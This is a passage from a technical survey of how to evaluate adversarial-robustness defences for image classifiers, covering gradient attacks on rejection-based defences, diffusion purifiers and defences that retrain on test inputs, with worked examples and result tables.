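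The CCAT results show how much the choice of attack can matter even when the gradient is available. CCAT's original evaluation used PGD with backtracking, which adjusts the step size based on whether the objective is improving. Chen and colleagues ran that attack for 1,000 steps with ten random restarts and compared it with HCMOA, which takes 200 steps but targets each wrong class separately and tries three step sizes. The table gives robust accuracy with rejection.

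| Dataset | Usual budget, backtracking | Usual budget, HCMOA | Larger budget, backtracking | Larger budget, HCMOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 88.5% | 83.2% | 85.3% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | 64.1% | 45.3% | 62.3% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.7% | 27.7% | 38.2% | 8.8% |

The larger budgets are 0.4 on MNIST and $16/255$ on the other two datasets. At the larger budget on SVHN, CCAT's measured accuracy was nearly seven times as high under the original attack as under HCMOA. CCAT rejects by a confidence threshold, so none of this difference comes from a substitute derivative.

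### One search for every step

An attack that includes $T(z)$ has to rerun the rejection search at every step, because the search's end point changes as $z$ moves. On CIFAR-10, each step of CHCMOA needs 12 gradients (ten for the search, one at $z$ and one at $T(z)$), while each step of HCMOA needs one. CHCMOA runs 200 steps for every combination of nine wrong classes, three step sizes and six starts (five random and one from the clean image), which comes to 32,400 steps, or about 389,000 gradients, per image.

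The attack needs even more computation when the defence is random. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) tests a defence that examines a recording, decides whether to purify it and then classifies it. The attack treats purification as the identity on the backward pass and averages the gradient over several random runs of the complete defence.

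Athalye and colleagues argue, however, that if two defences break equally often and one takes ten times as long to attack, the one that takes longer is no more robust. But an evaluator with limited computing time may use fewer steps or restarts, which will make the defence look stronger than it is. For CPR on CIFAR-10, HCMOA came within 0.2 points of CHCMOA with about a twelfth of the computation, so an evaluator could reasonably run HCMOA first and use CHCMOA only on the images on which HCMOA fails.

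## Differentiating through a few steps of the rejection search

A search that takes ten PGD steps is a fixed sequence of calculations, so an attacker can also differentiate through the steps. This method, called unrolling, applies the chain rule from the last step back to the first, as training software does with the layers of a network. Unlike the straight-through estimator, it gives the true derivative of the search as it was run. That derivative can still guide the attack poorly, because a short search may respond to a small change in the input quite differently from an exact search.

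### The chain rule over K steps

Take the search in the attack by Palumbo and colleagues, which looks near $z$ for the point with the highest boundary score $b$. Suppose it takes $K$ plain gradient steps of size $\eta$ and never reaches the edge of the ball:

$$w_0 = z, \qquad w_k = w_{k-1} + \eta\,\nabla b(w_{k-1}), \qquad p(z) \approx w_K.$$

Let $J_k$ be the matrix of derivatives of $w_k$ with respect to $z$. Then $J_0$ is the identity matrix $I$, and each step multiplies it by one more factor:

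$$J_k = \big(I + \eta H(w_{k-1})\big)\,J_{k-1},$$

where $H(w)$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $b$ at $w$. Second derivatives enter because each step already contains a gradient, and the chain rule differentiates it again.

The rejection-avoidance term is the distance $\|z - w_K\|$. If $u$ is the unit vector pointing from $w_K$ to $z$, the gradient of the Euclidean distance is

$$u - J_K^{\mathsf T} u.$$

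The first part is the effect of moving $z$ while the end point stays still, and the second corrects for the movement of the end point.

The attacker starts with $v = u$ and works backwards through the search, replacing $v$ with $v + \eta H(w_{k-1})v$ at each step, so they never have to build a matrix with 3,072 rows. The software computes $Hv$ by differentiating the single number $\nabla b(w)\cdot v$, which takes a few times as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

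As with the exact search, a pixel at the edge of an $\ell_\infty$ ball moves by the same amount as the attacker's pixel, so it adds nothing to the gradient of the distance.

### What it costs

Time and memory both grow in proportion to $K$. The search needs $K$ gradients in the forward pass and $K$ Hessian-vector products in the backward pass. On CIFAR-10, Palumbo and colleagues used ten search steps inside each of 100 attack steps. With those settings, unrolling requires 1,000 Hessian-vector products per image. If each takes as much compute as two or three gradients, unrolling multiplies the attack's compute by roughly three or four.

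The software normally keeps every layer's intermediate results for all $K$ gradient calculations, because the backward pass uses them. Checkpointing avoids this by storing only the points $w_0, \dots, w_{K-1}$ and recalculating each step when the backward pass reaches it. For ten steps on a CIFAR-10 image, the stored points amount to only 30,720 numbers, and the peak memory is about that of a single step. Time is therefore a bigger obstacle than memory for a search this short.

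### Sign steps remove the gradient

If the search uses PGD's usual sign steps, the derivative of each step's direction is zero almost everywhere. The term with $H$ then drops out of every factor, so $J_K = I$ and the gradient of the distance is $u - u = 0$. Unrolling the search uses compute but gives the attacker no information about how to avoid rejection. The software gives no warning, and the attack continues with only the cross-entropy term.

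On the line from the earlier sections, the decision boundary is at 0 and the rejection radius is 0.3, so a sign step of 15% of the radius is 0.045. A ten-step search from any starting point between 0.135 and 0.225 ends 0.18 to the left of where it began. The measured distance is therefore 0.18 throughout that range, even though the true distance to the boundary rises from 0.135 to 0.225.

Limits on pixel values are an exception. If the search pushes a pixel down to 0, the lowest allowed value, that pixel stays at 0 when the attacker changes $z$ slightly. The distance then has a gradient, but it mostly reflects which pixels were dark or bright.

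CHCMOA, the attack by Chen and colleagues, avoids this problem because its objective contains no distance. As long as pixels stay away from their limits, unrolling its sign-step search gives the same gradient as the straight-through method but takes more computation.

Plain gradient steps can end in the same failure if the attacker uses differentiation software with its default settings, which leave out second derivatives. The software then treats each step of a rejection search as a constant shift, and $J_K$ is again the identity. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024), a study of defences that purify images with diffusion models, found that earlier attacks had left out part of the gradient for a related reason. Some purifiers use a gradient to guide their own steps, so attacking them also requires second derivatives.

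The network can also cause second derivatives to be zero. Many image classifiers use only piecewise-linear operations up to the class scores, so the scores have no curvature except where the linear pieces meet. The boundary score is curved only because of the softmax function. With ten classes, $H$ therefore has rank at most nine, out of 3,072 dimensions. If an attacker replaced the probabilities with the gap between the two highest raw scores, this curvature would disappear too, and the distance would have no gradient even with plain steps and the right software settings.

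The attacker can restore some curvature by squaring the gap, or by replacing the sign with a smooth function such as $\tanh(g/\tau)$, where $g$ is a component of the gradient. If $\tau$ is very small, this function is flat nearly everywhere and the original problem returns. Plain gradient steps need no $\tau$, but their size depends on the network's confidence. On the line, the gradient of the boundary score has size 1.71 at 0.2 and only 0.008 where the network is 99.9% confident, so a search that starts where the network is that confident hardly moves.

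### A short search can point the wrong way

Suppose the attacker's input on the line has already crossed the boundary and is at $z = 0.2$, still inside the rejected band. The exact distance to the boundary is 0.2 and its slope is +1, so increasing the distance correctly moves the input further right.

Now unroll one plain gradient step of size 0.05. To the right of the boundary the score is $-\tanh(2w)$, so the step goes left by

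$$0.05 \times \frac{2}{\cosh^2(2z)} \approx 0.086.$$

The slope of this measured distance at 0.2 is about −0.13, so an attacker who follows it moves back towards the boundary. The score is steepest at the boundary and flattens out on either side. As the attacker moves away, the search starts where the score is flatter and takes a shorter step, so the measured distance falls even though the true distance grows.

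A longer search brings the measured distance closer to the true distance but makes its slope worse. The table compares the boundary score with a smooth alternative, $-q^2$, where $q$ is the signed gap between the two class probabilities. Both searches start at 0.2 and take plain steps of size 0.05.

| Search steps | Distance, boundary score | Slope | Distance, squared gap | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
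| 1 | 0.086 | −0.13 | 0.065 | +0.19 |
| 2 | 0.181 | −0.23 | 0.114 | +0.43 |
| 5 | 0.283 | −0.34 | 0.181 | +0.86 |
| 10 | 0.191 | −0.66 | 0.198 | +0.99 |
| Exact search | 0.200 | +1 | 0.200 | +1 |

With the boundary score, the search crosses 0 on its third step and then goes back and forth across it. The second derivative of the score is positive on both sides, so every factor in the chain rule is greater than 1 and the unrolled slope is negative for any number of steps. Shorter steps don't change this. The sharp bend that should draw nearby searches towards the same point is at the boundary, where the second derivative doesn't exist. The end point stays within 0.1 of the boundary, so the measured distance grows over larger ranges of $z$, but in jumps that the derivative doesn't capture.

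The squared gap has a smooth maximum at the boundary. Near this maximum the factors are about 0.6, so their product shrinks towards zero as steps are added, and the slope approaches the correct value. An attacker unrolling the search should first change the score, then use enough steps for the search to settle.

Unrolling also helps with ties along the boundary, which the implicit function theorem could not resolve, because it differentiates the route the search took to one of the tied points. Near a flat boundary, the factors shrink movement across the boundary and leave movement along it unchanged, so the gradient of the distance approaches the unit vector pointing directly away from the boundary. Ten steps may be too few for real networks, whose boundaries are curved and whose gradients vary in size from place to place.

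On the line, the wrong slope would not stop the attack, because at 0.2 the cross-entropy has a slope of 2.76, which outweighs the distance term's −0.66 when that term has a weight of 1. The error could matter more for images, where the two terms may have their steepest slopes in different pixels.

### The test on a rejection search

Palumbo and colleagues considered unrolling for their own attack. In an appendix to the 2023 preprint, they call it "extremely expensive" and report that it did not improve their results. The 2024 version repeats this word for word. Neither version states the accuracy with unrolling, how many steps they unrolled, or whether those steps used the sign of the gradient.

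This is weak evidence, though it comes from people with good reason to want a stronger attack. The result might be due to sign steps, a sharp boundary score, or an objective dominated by the cross-entropy. Palumbo and colleagues instead argue that the best point found by the search should barely move when the attacker takes a small step.

A factor of three or four matters because it multiplies the running time of an attack that is already slow. In their main experiments, Palumbo and colleagues repeat the attack over ten rounds and train a new network in each.

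### Evidence from purification defences

Exact gradients have worked much better against purification defences. The table gives fuller results from *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* on CIFAR-10 with a budget of $8/255$. ADP, DiffPure and GDMP remove noise with a generative model, DISCO rebuilds the image with another kind of network, and SODEF passes the classifier's internal features through a differential equation. The adjoint method computes a gradient by solving a second equation backwards, which saves memory but makes the gradient depend on the accuracy of the numerical solver.

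| Defence | Accuracy, BPDA | Accuracy, adjoint method | Accuracy, direct gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 66.9% | – | 33.5% |
| DiffPure | 81.5% | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | – | 24.1% |
| DISCO | 47.2% | – | 0% |
| SODEF | – | 57.8% | 49.3% |

The direct gradient gave the strongest attack in every row. SODEF's base network scores 53.7% without the defence. SODEF appeared to improve on this score when attacked with the adjoint gradient, but the direct gradient showed that it made the network slightly worse.

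The figures for DiffPure and GDMP in the last column come from approximate gradients. Computing exact gradients took too much memory, so the attack differentiated through a surrogate process with fewer denoising steps and then tested the images on the full defence. The approximation was good enough to leave DiffPure's accuracy 28 points lower than the adjoint method did. The choice of attack also mattered. With the same kind of gradient, AutoAttack left DiffPure at 63.6%, while PGD with gradients averaged over the defence's random noise lowered it to 46.8%.

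*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* had already tested ADP in 2022. ADP's developers reported 69.7% accuracy under BPDA, but its purification steps are ordinary forward passes of a network, so an attacker can differentiate them directly. Doing so cut the accuracy to 33.7%. This is almost the same as the figure in the table, even though the 2022 attack took ten steps and averaged each gradient over 200 random runs, while the later attack took 200 steps with 20 runs each. The 2022 attack also left the calculation of ADP's step size out of the gradient, but including it did not make the attack stronger.

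Another defence in the 2022 study is closer to a rejection search. It takes one normalised gradient step on the input to make the image look clean to a second network, then classifies the result. The published accuracy was 65.1%, and an attack that passed gradients through the step reduced it to 12.6%. The base network alone scored 7.7%. Most of the drop may have come from attacking the complete defence properly rather than from differentiating through the step, because the original evaluation used only images transferred from attacks on other networks, and the new attack also used far more restarts. If the normalisation is the sign function, the derivative of the step is the identity anyway.

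The same study broke other defences that rely on optimisation, without using exact gradients. One runs five PGD steps on the input for each of eleven search radii and keeps the best result. The attack used BPDA but averaged the gradients at the intermediate images instead of using only the gradient at the last image, and it cut accuracy from the published 51.0% to 3.7%. Another defence adjusts the network's internal activations by gradient descent, and BPDA reduced its accuracy from 34.5% to 5.6% with a budget of $2/255$. Exact gradients could have lowered these figures by only a few more points. The study recommends attacking the full defence directly where possible, and trying several approximations where the steps aren't differentiable or the gradient vanishes over many iterations.

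### Why an exact gradient is easy to get wrong

Diffusion purifiers often take dozens of steps, so memory is a bigger problem for them than for a ten-step rejection search. *DiffAttack* (2023) divides the process into segments to save memory, and adds a second loss on the intermediate images because the gradient may vanish or explode. *ADBM* (2024) describes checkpointing as a way to get DiffPure's full gradient, but finds that an earlier attack of this kind used too few iterations or random runs to be reliable.

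Kassis and colleagues found faults in all the earlier checkpointing attacks they examined. Rounding caused some to recalculate the steps at slightly different times from the forward pass. Others did not reuse the forward pass's random noise, which makes little difference for a plain purifier but can distort the gradient of a guided one. Averaging over too few runs also made the gradient noisy. Their software corrects these errors and can average over up to 128 purifications of a CIFAR-10 image at once.

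Kassis and colleagues report robust accuracy below 17.19% with the corrected gradients and a stricter test. That test counts an image as broken if any of several random purifications leads to a wrong label, so the figure does not show how much the gradients contributed. They also report that AutoAttack with their gradients clearly beat earlier attacks under the usual test, which purifies each image once. Extra losses like the one in *DiffAttack*, they found, weakened the attack. This suggests that part of the earlier trouble with vanishing gradients came from faulty calculations.

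Later work has largely adopted exact gradients for diffusion purifiers. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests purifiers on images of web pages, differentiates through every denoising step with checkpointing and uses BPDA only for JPEG compression. When the evaluators ran the attack longer and added a restart, one purifier's accuracy dropped by another 15 points. They used only 20 pages, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but exact gradients clearly do not guarantee that the attack has converged.

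*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) gives a reason why exact gradients matter so much for these defences. Blurring and JPEG compression barely change an image, so BPDA's identity approximation works fairly well on them, but it is much less effective against diffusion purifiers, which alter even clean images considerably. A rejection search changes an image so little that it is closer to blurring and JPEG compression, although a small change alone does not make the identity approximation accurate.

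Purifiers that optimise each image may still be harder to attack. Kassis and colleagues designed an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes to an image instead of limiting how much each pixel can change. In *TARO* (2026), this attack reduced two standard diffusion purifiers to 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but two purifiers that optimise each image, including the paper's own defence, did much better. Those two may be more robust, or the attack may have had a worse gradient to follow.

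The success of exact gradients against purifiers does not carry over directly to rejection searches. A denoising step is usually a forward pass through a smooth network, so the attacker needs only first derivatives, and the classifier's loss at the end point gives a clear direction. A step of a rejection search is itself a gradient, often reduced to its sign. The attack by Palumbo and colleagues then measures a distance that may not change with that step. Unrolling the search with plain gradient steps and a smooth score would be a fairer test than any they describe.

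## Holding the maximiser fixed during each attack step

Palumbo and colleagues chose a cheaper method than unrolling. Their attack runs the rejection search, notes where it ends, and treats that point as a constant when it takes the gradient. Against a fixed network, one step of the attack goes like this:

1. Look up the label that the base classifier gives to the current input $z$.
2. If the label is wrong, search within $r$ of $z$ for the point $p$ with the highest boundary score.
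3. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy at $z$. If the label is wrong, add $\lambda$ times the gradient of $\|z-p\|$, with $p$ held constant.
4. Take a PGD step and project back into $B_\varepsilon(x)$.

The next step starts with a new search from the new input. We call $p$ the frozen maximiser.

With $p$ constant, the gradient of the Euclidean distance is the unit vector $u = (z-p)/\|z-p\|$. The attacker can compute this without a backward pass, so each step on CIFAR-10 needs at most 11 gradients (ten for the search and one for the cross-entropy), and a run of 100 steps needs at most 1,100. CHCMOA, the strongest attack that Chen and colleagues ran on their own rejection search, used about 389,000 gradients per image.

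The attacker has to mark $p$ as a constant in the code. Otherwise the software may differentiate through the sign steps of the search, which leaves the distance term with no gradient, as with unrolling.

The same $\lambda$ can also have quite different effects depending on the norm in the distance term, which Palumbo and colleagues don't specify. The Euclidean gradient is spread over all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, at about 0.018 each if it is even, whereas the $\ell_\infty$ gradient acts only on the values that differ most between $z$ and $p$.

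### Why the attacker can treat the point as fixed

Palumbo and colleagues justify freezing $p$ informally. Moving $z$ slightly hardly changes the search region, so if the decision boundary is also smooth, the best point in the region should stay the same unless it lies near the region's edge.

That exception is common. Whenever the defence accepts $z$, the boundary is out of reach and the best point normally lies on the edge, so the argument fails for most clean images and most successful attacks. It does apply in the rejected band between them, where the attacker most needs a direction to move in.

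The attack's steps are also large on CIFAR-10, where each one changes a colour value by up to 1/255, half the rejection radius of 2/255. A boundary point is only certain to stay within the radius after a step if it started within half the radius. The argument fits better on MNIST, where the step is 0.01 and the radius is 0.075. Running a new search after every step limits the error in both cases.

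There is a stronger justification, which doesn't need the point to stay still. Suppose the boundary is within reach and the search returns the nearest point on it. The distance term is then

$$\|z-p(z)\| = \min_{q \,\in\, \text{boundary}} \|z-q\|.$$

The boundary doesn't depend on $z$, so the envelope theorem applies. If the nearest point is unique, the attacker gets the exact gradient of the distance by holding that point constant, even though it can move with $z$. For example, if $z$ moves parallel to a flat boundary, the nearest point moves with it, but this movement is perpendicular to $u$ and doesn't change the distance to first order.

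The search may return a boundary point that isn't the nearest. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the boundary is the vertical axis, the attacker is at $(0.1, 0)$ and the radius is 0.3. If the search returns $(0, 0.28)$, the frozen gradient is about $(0.34, -0.94)$, which points mostly parallel to the boundary. When the boundary is flat, the gradient has a component away from it whichever point the search returns, so a poor search slows the attack but doesn't reverse it. This isn't guaranteed when the boundary is strongly curved.

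### Where the frozen gradient is wrong

In the one-dimensional example, the boundary is at 0, the rejection radius is 0.3, and the clean input is at −0.5 with true label −1. The table compares the true slope of the distance with the slope the attacker gets by holding $p$ fixed.

| Position of $z$ | Best point $p(z)$ | True slope | Frozen slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| below −0.3 | $z + 0.3$ | 0 | −1 |
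| −0.3 to 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0 to 0.3 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| above 0.3 | $z - 0.3$ | 0 | +1 |

The frozen slope is exact within 0.3 of the boundary and wrong everywhere else.

Above 0.3 the error is useful. The defence already accepts the wrong label there, and the extra push moves the input further from the boundary, which leaves some margin in case the attacker's search was inaccurate. The error also helps when class +1 ends at 0.8, so that the defence accepts only the points between 0.3 and 0.5 within the attacker's budget. The true slope is zero throughout that range, but the frozen slope moves the input right if it is below 0.4 and left if it is above 0.4. This brings it towards the middle, as far as possible from both boundaries.

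Below −0.3 the error harms the attack, because it pushes the input away from the boundary the attacker has to cross. At the clean input the cross-entropy has a slope of 0.48. With $\lambda = 1$ the frozen term contributes −1, so the total slope is −0.52 and the attack moves left. The cross-entropy gets flatter in that direction, so the attack keeps moving left until it reaches −1.5, the limit of the budget, where the classifier accepts the input with its correct label.

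With the same weight, the attack would have got across using the exact gradient, which is zero at the clean input. With the frozen gradient and a constant weight, it gets across only if $\lambda$ is below 0.48.

### Switching the weight off until the label changes

Palumbo and colleagues avoid the retreat by setting $\lambda$ to zero while the label is still correct. The table shows this attack on the line, with $\lambda = 1$ after the crossing. Each step is 0.15, which is half the rejection radius, the same ratio as on CIFAR-10.

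| Step | $z$ | Label | Decision | Cross-entropy slope | Frozen term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −1 | accept | 0.48 | off | 0.48 |
| 1 | −0.35 | −1 | accept | 0.79 | off | 0.79 |
| 2 | −0.20 | −1 | reject | 1.24 | off | 1.24 |
| 3 | −0.05 | −1 | reject | 1.80 | off | 1.80 |
| 4 | 0.10 | +1 | reject | 2.39 | +1 | 3.39 |
| 5 | 0.25 | +1 | reject | 2.92 | +1 | 3.92 |
| 6 | 0.40 | +1 | accept | 3.33 | +1 | 4.33 |

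The attack succeeds at step 6. Cross-entropy alone would have taken the same path, because on this line it always points right.

With more than two classes, the distance term can provide information that cross-entropy can't. Suppose an attacked photograph of a cat now has probability 0.49 for "dog", 0.48 for "horse" and 0.03 for "cat". The cross-entropy is high (3.5) and depends only on the probability of "cat". But a tiny further change to the image would switch the predicted class from "dog" to "horse", so the defence rejects it. The search will probably find the boundary between those two classes, and the frozen term then pushes the image away from it.

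Switching also makes $\lambda$ easier to choose. In the earlier example with two coordinates, where $m = 0.55 - u$ and $g = u - 0.5v - 0.2$, no constant weight ended at a successful point. Suppose the attack uses the same objective but leaves out $g$ while the label is unchanged, with steps of 0.1 times the gradient. The first six steps take the input to $(0.6, 0)$, where the label is "dog". With $\lambda = 1$, the attack then increases only $v$ and succeeds after 23 steps in total. With $\lambda = 2$, it repeatedly crosses back over the boundary and returns, but each round trip adds 0.1 to $v$, and it succeeds after 24 steps. A weight of 10 also works. A weight of 0.5 still fails, because the misclassification term keeps increasing $u$ after the crossing and the $g$ term is too weak to compensate.

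The selective attack of Bryniarski and colleagues would drop the misclassification term at that point. Palumbo and colleagues keep the term, so they still need a large enough weight, but too large a weight does much less harm than before.

The switch can't help an attacker who has crossed the boundary in the wrong place. In the first example of a cat on a line, "dog" covers a strip from 0.5 to 0.7, which is too narrow for the defence to accept any point in it. Entering the strip turns on the distance term, which at best moves the attack to the middle. If the attack leaves the strip, the label becomes "cat" again and cross-entropy pulls it back in.

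### How much the weight mattered in practice

Palumbo and colleagues report low sensitivity to the weight $\lambda$, but their plots cover only MNIST and weights up to 2. The attack's success rate and the rejection rate changed little against adversarial training with rejection. Against their full defence, which retrains on the test inputs, the success rate was again stable, but the rejection rate peaked at intermediate weights.

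The MNIST results are weak evidence about other datasets. Adding the distance term lowered robust accuracy on MNIST by only 0.4 points, so nearly any weight $\lambda$ would have given similar results. On CIFAR-10 the term made a difference of 6.6 points, so a plot of $\lambda$ for that dataset would be much more informative.

Switching a loss term on and off causes a problem when PGD compares points by their loss. In one check, Palumbo and colleagues reversed the attacker's second goal by giving its term a weight of −10, so the attack looked for inputs that the defence mislabels and rejects. The term is off for correctly labelled inputs, so these received no penalty. PGD therefore selected them, and the attack often failed. Palumbo and colleagues fixed this by making PGD keep the highest-loss point among those that succeed.

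The ordinary attack might benefit from the same fix, which the paper describes only for the reversed version. The distance term strongly affects the direction of each step but has very little effect on which point the attack returns. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, with $\lambda = 1$ and a radius of 2/255, it adds at most 0.008 to the loss under the $\ell_\infty$ norm and 0.43 under the Euclidean norm. The cross-entropy of two attacked images can easily differ by more than that, as in the confidence-threshold example, where the rejected image had the higher loss. If PGD keeps the point with the highest loss, it may therefore discard a successful point and return a rejected one.

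### Freezing the point or freezing the offset

The straight-through estimator, which Chen and colleagues use, also replaces the derivative of the search with a constant. Let $T(z) = z + \delta(z)$ be the point where a rejection search ends. Freezing this point sets the derivative of $T$ to zero, whereas the straight-through estimator freezes only the offset $\delta$, so the derivative of $T$ is the identity.

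To compare them, let $C$ be whatever matrix the attacker uses in place of the true derivative of $T$. Let $u$ be the unit vector from $T(z)$ to $z$, and $g$ the gradient of $\log p_j$ at $T(z)$. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_z \|z - T(z)\| = (I - C)^{\mathsf T} u, \qquad \nabla_z \log p_j(T(z)) = C^{\mathsf T} g.$$

Putting in the two constants gives this result:

| Approximation | $C$ | Gradient of the distance | Gradient of $\log p_j(T(z))$ |
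|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the point | $0$ | $u$ | $0$ |
| Freeze the offset | $I$ | $0$ | $g$ |

Each approximation removes the signal from the other attack's objective. With the straight-through estimator, the attack by Palumbo and colleagues becomes ordinary PGD on cross-entropy. With a frozen point, CHCMOA follows the same gradient as HCMOA, the simpler attack that only raises confidence in the wrong label, but still runs a search at every step. PDIA would do worse still. It tries to cause a rejection by making class $j$ likely at $z$ and unlikely at $T(z)$, but freezing the point leaves only the term that raises confidence in $j$ at $z$, which tends to make the defence accept.

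The two groups can make opposite assumptions because their searches end in different places. A search for the highest boundary score stops at the decision boundary if it can reach it, and that boundary doesn't move when the attacker does. The search that Chen and colleagues differentiate usually continues to the edge of the region, which moves with the attacker.

At each step, an attacker could also hold the point fixed if the search ends inside the region and the offset fixed if it ends on the edge. On the line, this gives the exact slope of the distance wherever that slope exists. With $\lambda = 1$, the attack would no longer retreat from the clean input, though a larger $\lambda$ could still stop it between −0.3 and 0. The attack would also lose the useful push above 0.3. Switching $\lambda$ off before the crossing is simpler and keeps that push.

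### The ablation on a fixed model

Palumbo and colleagues measured how much the distance term contributes by attacking one adversarially trained network with rejection for each dataset, using several attack losses. The table gives robust accuracy with rejection, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The 2024 version reports the same figures as the preprint.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
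| AutoAttack | 98.0% | 59.2% |
| PGD, cross-entropy only | 97.7% | 52.4% |
| PGD, distance term, search by cross-entropy | 97.4% | 47.0% |
| PGD, distance term, search by boundary score | 97.3% | 45.8% |

AutoAttack is normally stronger than plain PGD. For adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks without rejection, Palumbo and colleagues list 44.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and 47.8% under PGD. With rejection, the order reverses and AutoAttack is 6.8 points weaker than PGD. AutoAttack searches only for a wrong label, while PGD keeps raising the cross-entropy after the label changes and so often ends further from the boundary.

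Most of the benefit from the distance term doesn't depend on the boundary score. The term lowers CIFAR-10 accuracy by 5.4 points when cross-entropy guides the search, and the boundary score lowers it by another 1.2. On the line, the exact distance has no slope when the search uses cross-entropy, but the frozen gradient still works. At $z = 0.1$, the cross-entropy search ends at −0.2 and the boundary-score search ends at 0. Both points are to the left of $z$, so both frozen gradients are +1. The attacker uses only the direction from $p$ to $z$, which doesn't change here when the cross-entropy search overshoots the boundary.

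The directions may differ somewhat for images, which could account for the last 1.2 points. That gap could also be due to chance, since the comparison covers one network per dataset and gives no margin of error.

### The rival multi-target loss

The preprint's per-label attack minimises a multi-target loss that uses the value the inner search finds instead of the point where it finds it. After trying every wrong label $y'$, the attack returns the candidate with the lowest loss. With the same numbers of steps as before, it computes about 10,800 gradients per CIFAR-10 image, roughly ten times as many as the attack with the distance term.

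Palumbo and colleagues give no figure for their claim that the distance term is stronger. The claim is worth checking because the multi-target loss is nearly the same as CHCMOA's objective with the sign reversed. Both reward a high probability for the chosen wrong label $y'$ at $z$ and at the worst point nearby. To find that point, the multi-target search always lowers the probability of $y'$, while CHCMOA uses the defence's own search, which lowers the probability of the current label. Once the current label is $y'$, exact searches would make the two objectives identical apart from sign.

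Choosing the final candidate by lowest loss may have made the multi-target attack look weaker than it is. The defence may reject that candidate but accept another of the nine that has a higher loss. An evaluator who ran the defence's check on all nine would count that image as broken.

The distance term may be stronger, judging from the two groups' results. On CIFAR-10, CHCMOA brought the accuracy of an adversarially trained network 3.3 points below AutoAttack's figure, while the full loss of Palumbo and colleagues brought theirs 13.4 points below. But the networks and the rejection radii differed (the radii were about 1.4 and 2 on the scale from 0 to 255). Running both attacks on the same network would be a much better test.

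### Two figures for what seems to be the same model

The main results table in both versions lists adversarial training with rejection at 63.4% on CIFAR-10. The ablation gives 45.8% for what looks like the same kind of model, attacked with PGD on the same loss. Palumbo and colleagues call the ablation's network "the AT+Rejection model", which matches the name in the main table. They don't explain the 17.6-point gap.

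A mix-up over the loss can't be the whole explanation. AutoAttack was the weakest attack in the ablation, yet it reduced accuracy to 59.2%, below the main table's 63.4%. If both tables described the same network with the same rejection settings, the 63.4% would have come from an attack weaker than AutoAttack, even though it is labelled as the strongest attack's result.

A different training budget is another possible explanation. The 2024 version includes a network trained with a budget of 4/255 and attacked at 8/255, but its accuracy is 56.4%, which matches neither figure. On MNIST, the main table instead has the lower accuracy, 96.8% compared with 97.3% in the ablation. A weaker attack in the main table would have raised accuracy there on both datasets, so the networks probably differ too.

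A transfer attack, which finds adversarial images on a stand-in network and tries them on the real one, could also produce a gap like the one on CIFAR-10. Palumbo and colleagues use a transfer attack when they test PGD against their retraining defence, but for adversarial training with rejection they describe a direct attack on the model.

The main table gives 44.8% for adversarial training without rejection. If the networks are otherwise comparable, rejection adds 18.6 points using the main table's figure of 63.4%, but only one point using the ablation's 45.8%. The classifier behind the higher figure rejected 38.4% of its inputs, so more than half of the 63.4% may come from images on which the attack was rejected, and a better attack might have found accepted versions of some of them. Until someone explains the difference, 45.8% is the safer estimate of how robust this kind of defence is.

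## Attacking a rejecting defence that retrains on the attacked inputs

In the attacks so far, the attacker has always had the network's weights. This is not the case with the full defence that Palumbo and colleagues propose, because it trains a new network after the attacker has submitted the inputs. Such defences, called transductive, train on a batch of unlabelled test inputs together with the labelled training data, and then label only that batch.

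### No fixed network to differentiate

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, describe a game in which each side moves once. The attacker changes each clean test input within the perturbation budget and submits the whole set, $U$. The defender runs a training procedure $\Gamma$ on the labelled data and $U$, and labels $U$ with the resulting network. With $\mathcal{L}$ for the average loss against the true labels, the attacker wants

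$$\max_U \; \mathcal{L}\big(\Gamma(U),\, U\big).$$

$U$ appears twice because changing an input also changes the network that will label it. The attacker knows the training data and procedure, but not the random numbers that training uses, such as the initial weights. The defender draws those after the attacker has changed the inputs.

Training is in principle another inner optimisation, like a rejection search, but far longer. A rejection search takes about ten steps on one image, whereas on CIFAR-10 the defence by Palumbo and colleagues makes 40 passes through 50,000 training images, with ten PGD steps per image in each pass. Unrolling this training is impractical, and no simple function approximates it closely enough to supply a substitute derivative.

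The attacker can still hold the result of retraining constant, as with the frozen maximiser. The fixed-point attack holds a whole network constant. It trains a network on the current inputs, attacks that network as if it were final, retrains on the attacked inputs and repeats.

This is harder to justify than freezing a point. The envelope theorem would support it for small steps if the defender minimised the same loss that the attacker maximises. But the defender has no labels for the test inputs, so it minimises a different loss, and the steps may not be small because each round of the attack may use the whole perturbation budget.

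The attack can also cycle. Suppose the attacker can change an image in three ways, and training produces network A or network B depending on which change the defender last trained on. The table gives the attacker's loss.

| Change | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 3 |
| Right | 3 | 0 |
| Up | 2 | 2 |

Training on "right" produces network B, which handles "right" but is weak against "left". Training on "left" produces network A, which has the opposite weakness. The fixed-point attack alternates between "left" and "right" forever, because each attack that beats the previous network fails against the one retrained on it.

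### Attacking every network trained so far

The remedy from Chen, Wu and colleagues is to look for inputs that fool many versions of the defender's network at once. Adversarial inputs often transfer from one network to another, so a set that fools every network in a varied collection has a better chance against one the attacker has never seen. Their Greedy Model Space Attack (GMSA) builds the collection as it goes:

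1. Start with an initial network.
2. Change each test input to raise its loss against all the networks collected so far.
3. Run the defender's training on the changed inputs and add the new network to the collection.
4. Repeat, and at the end submit the set that did best against the network trained on it.

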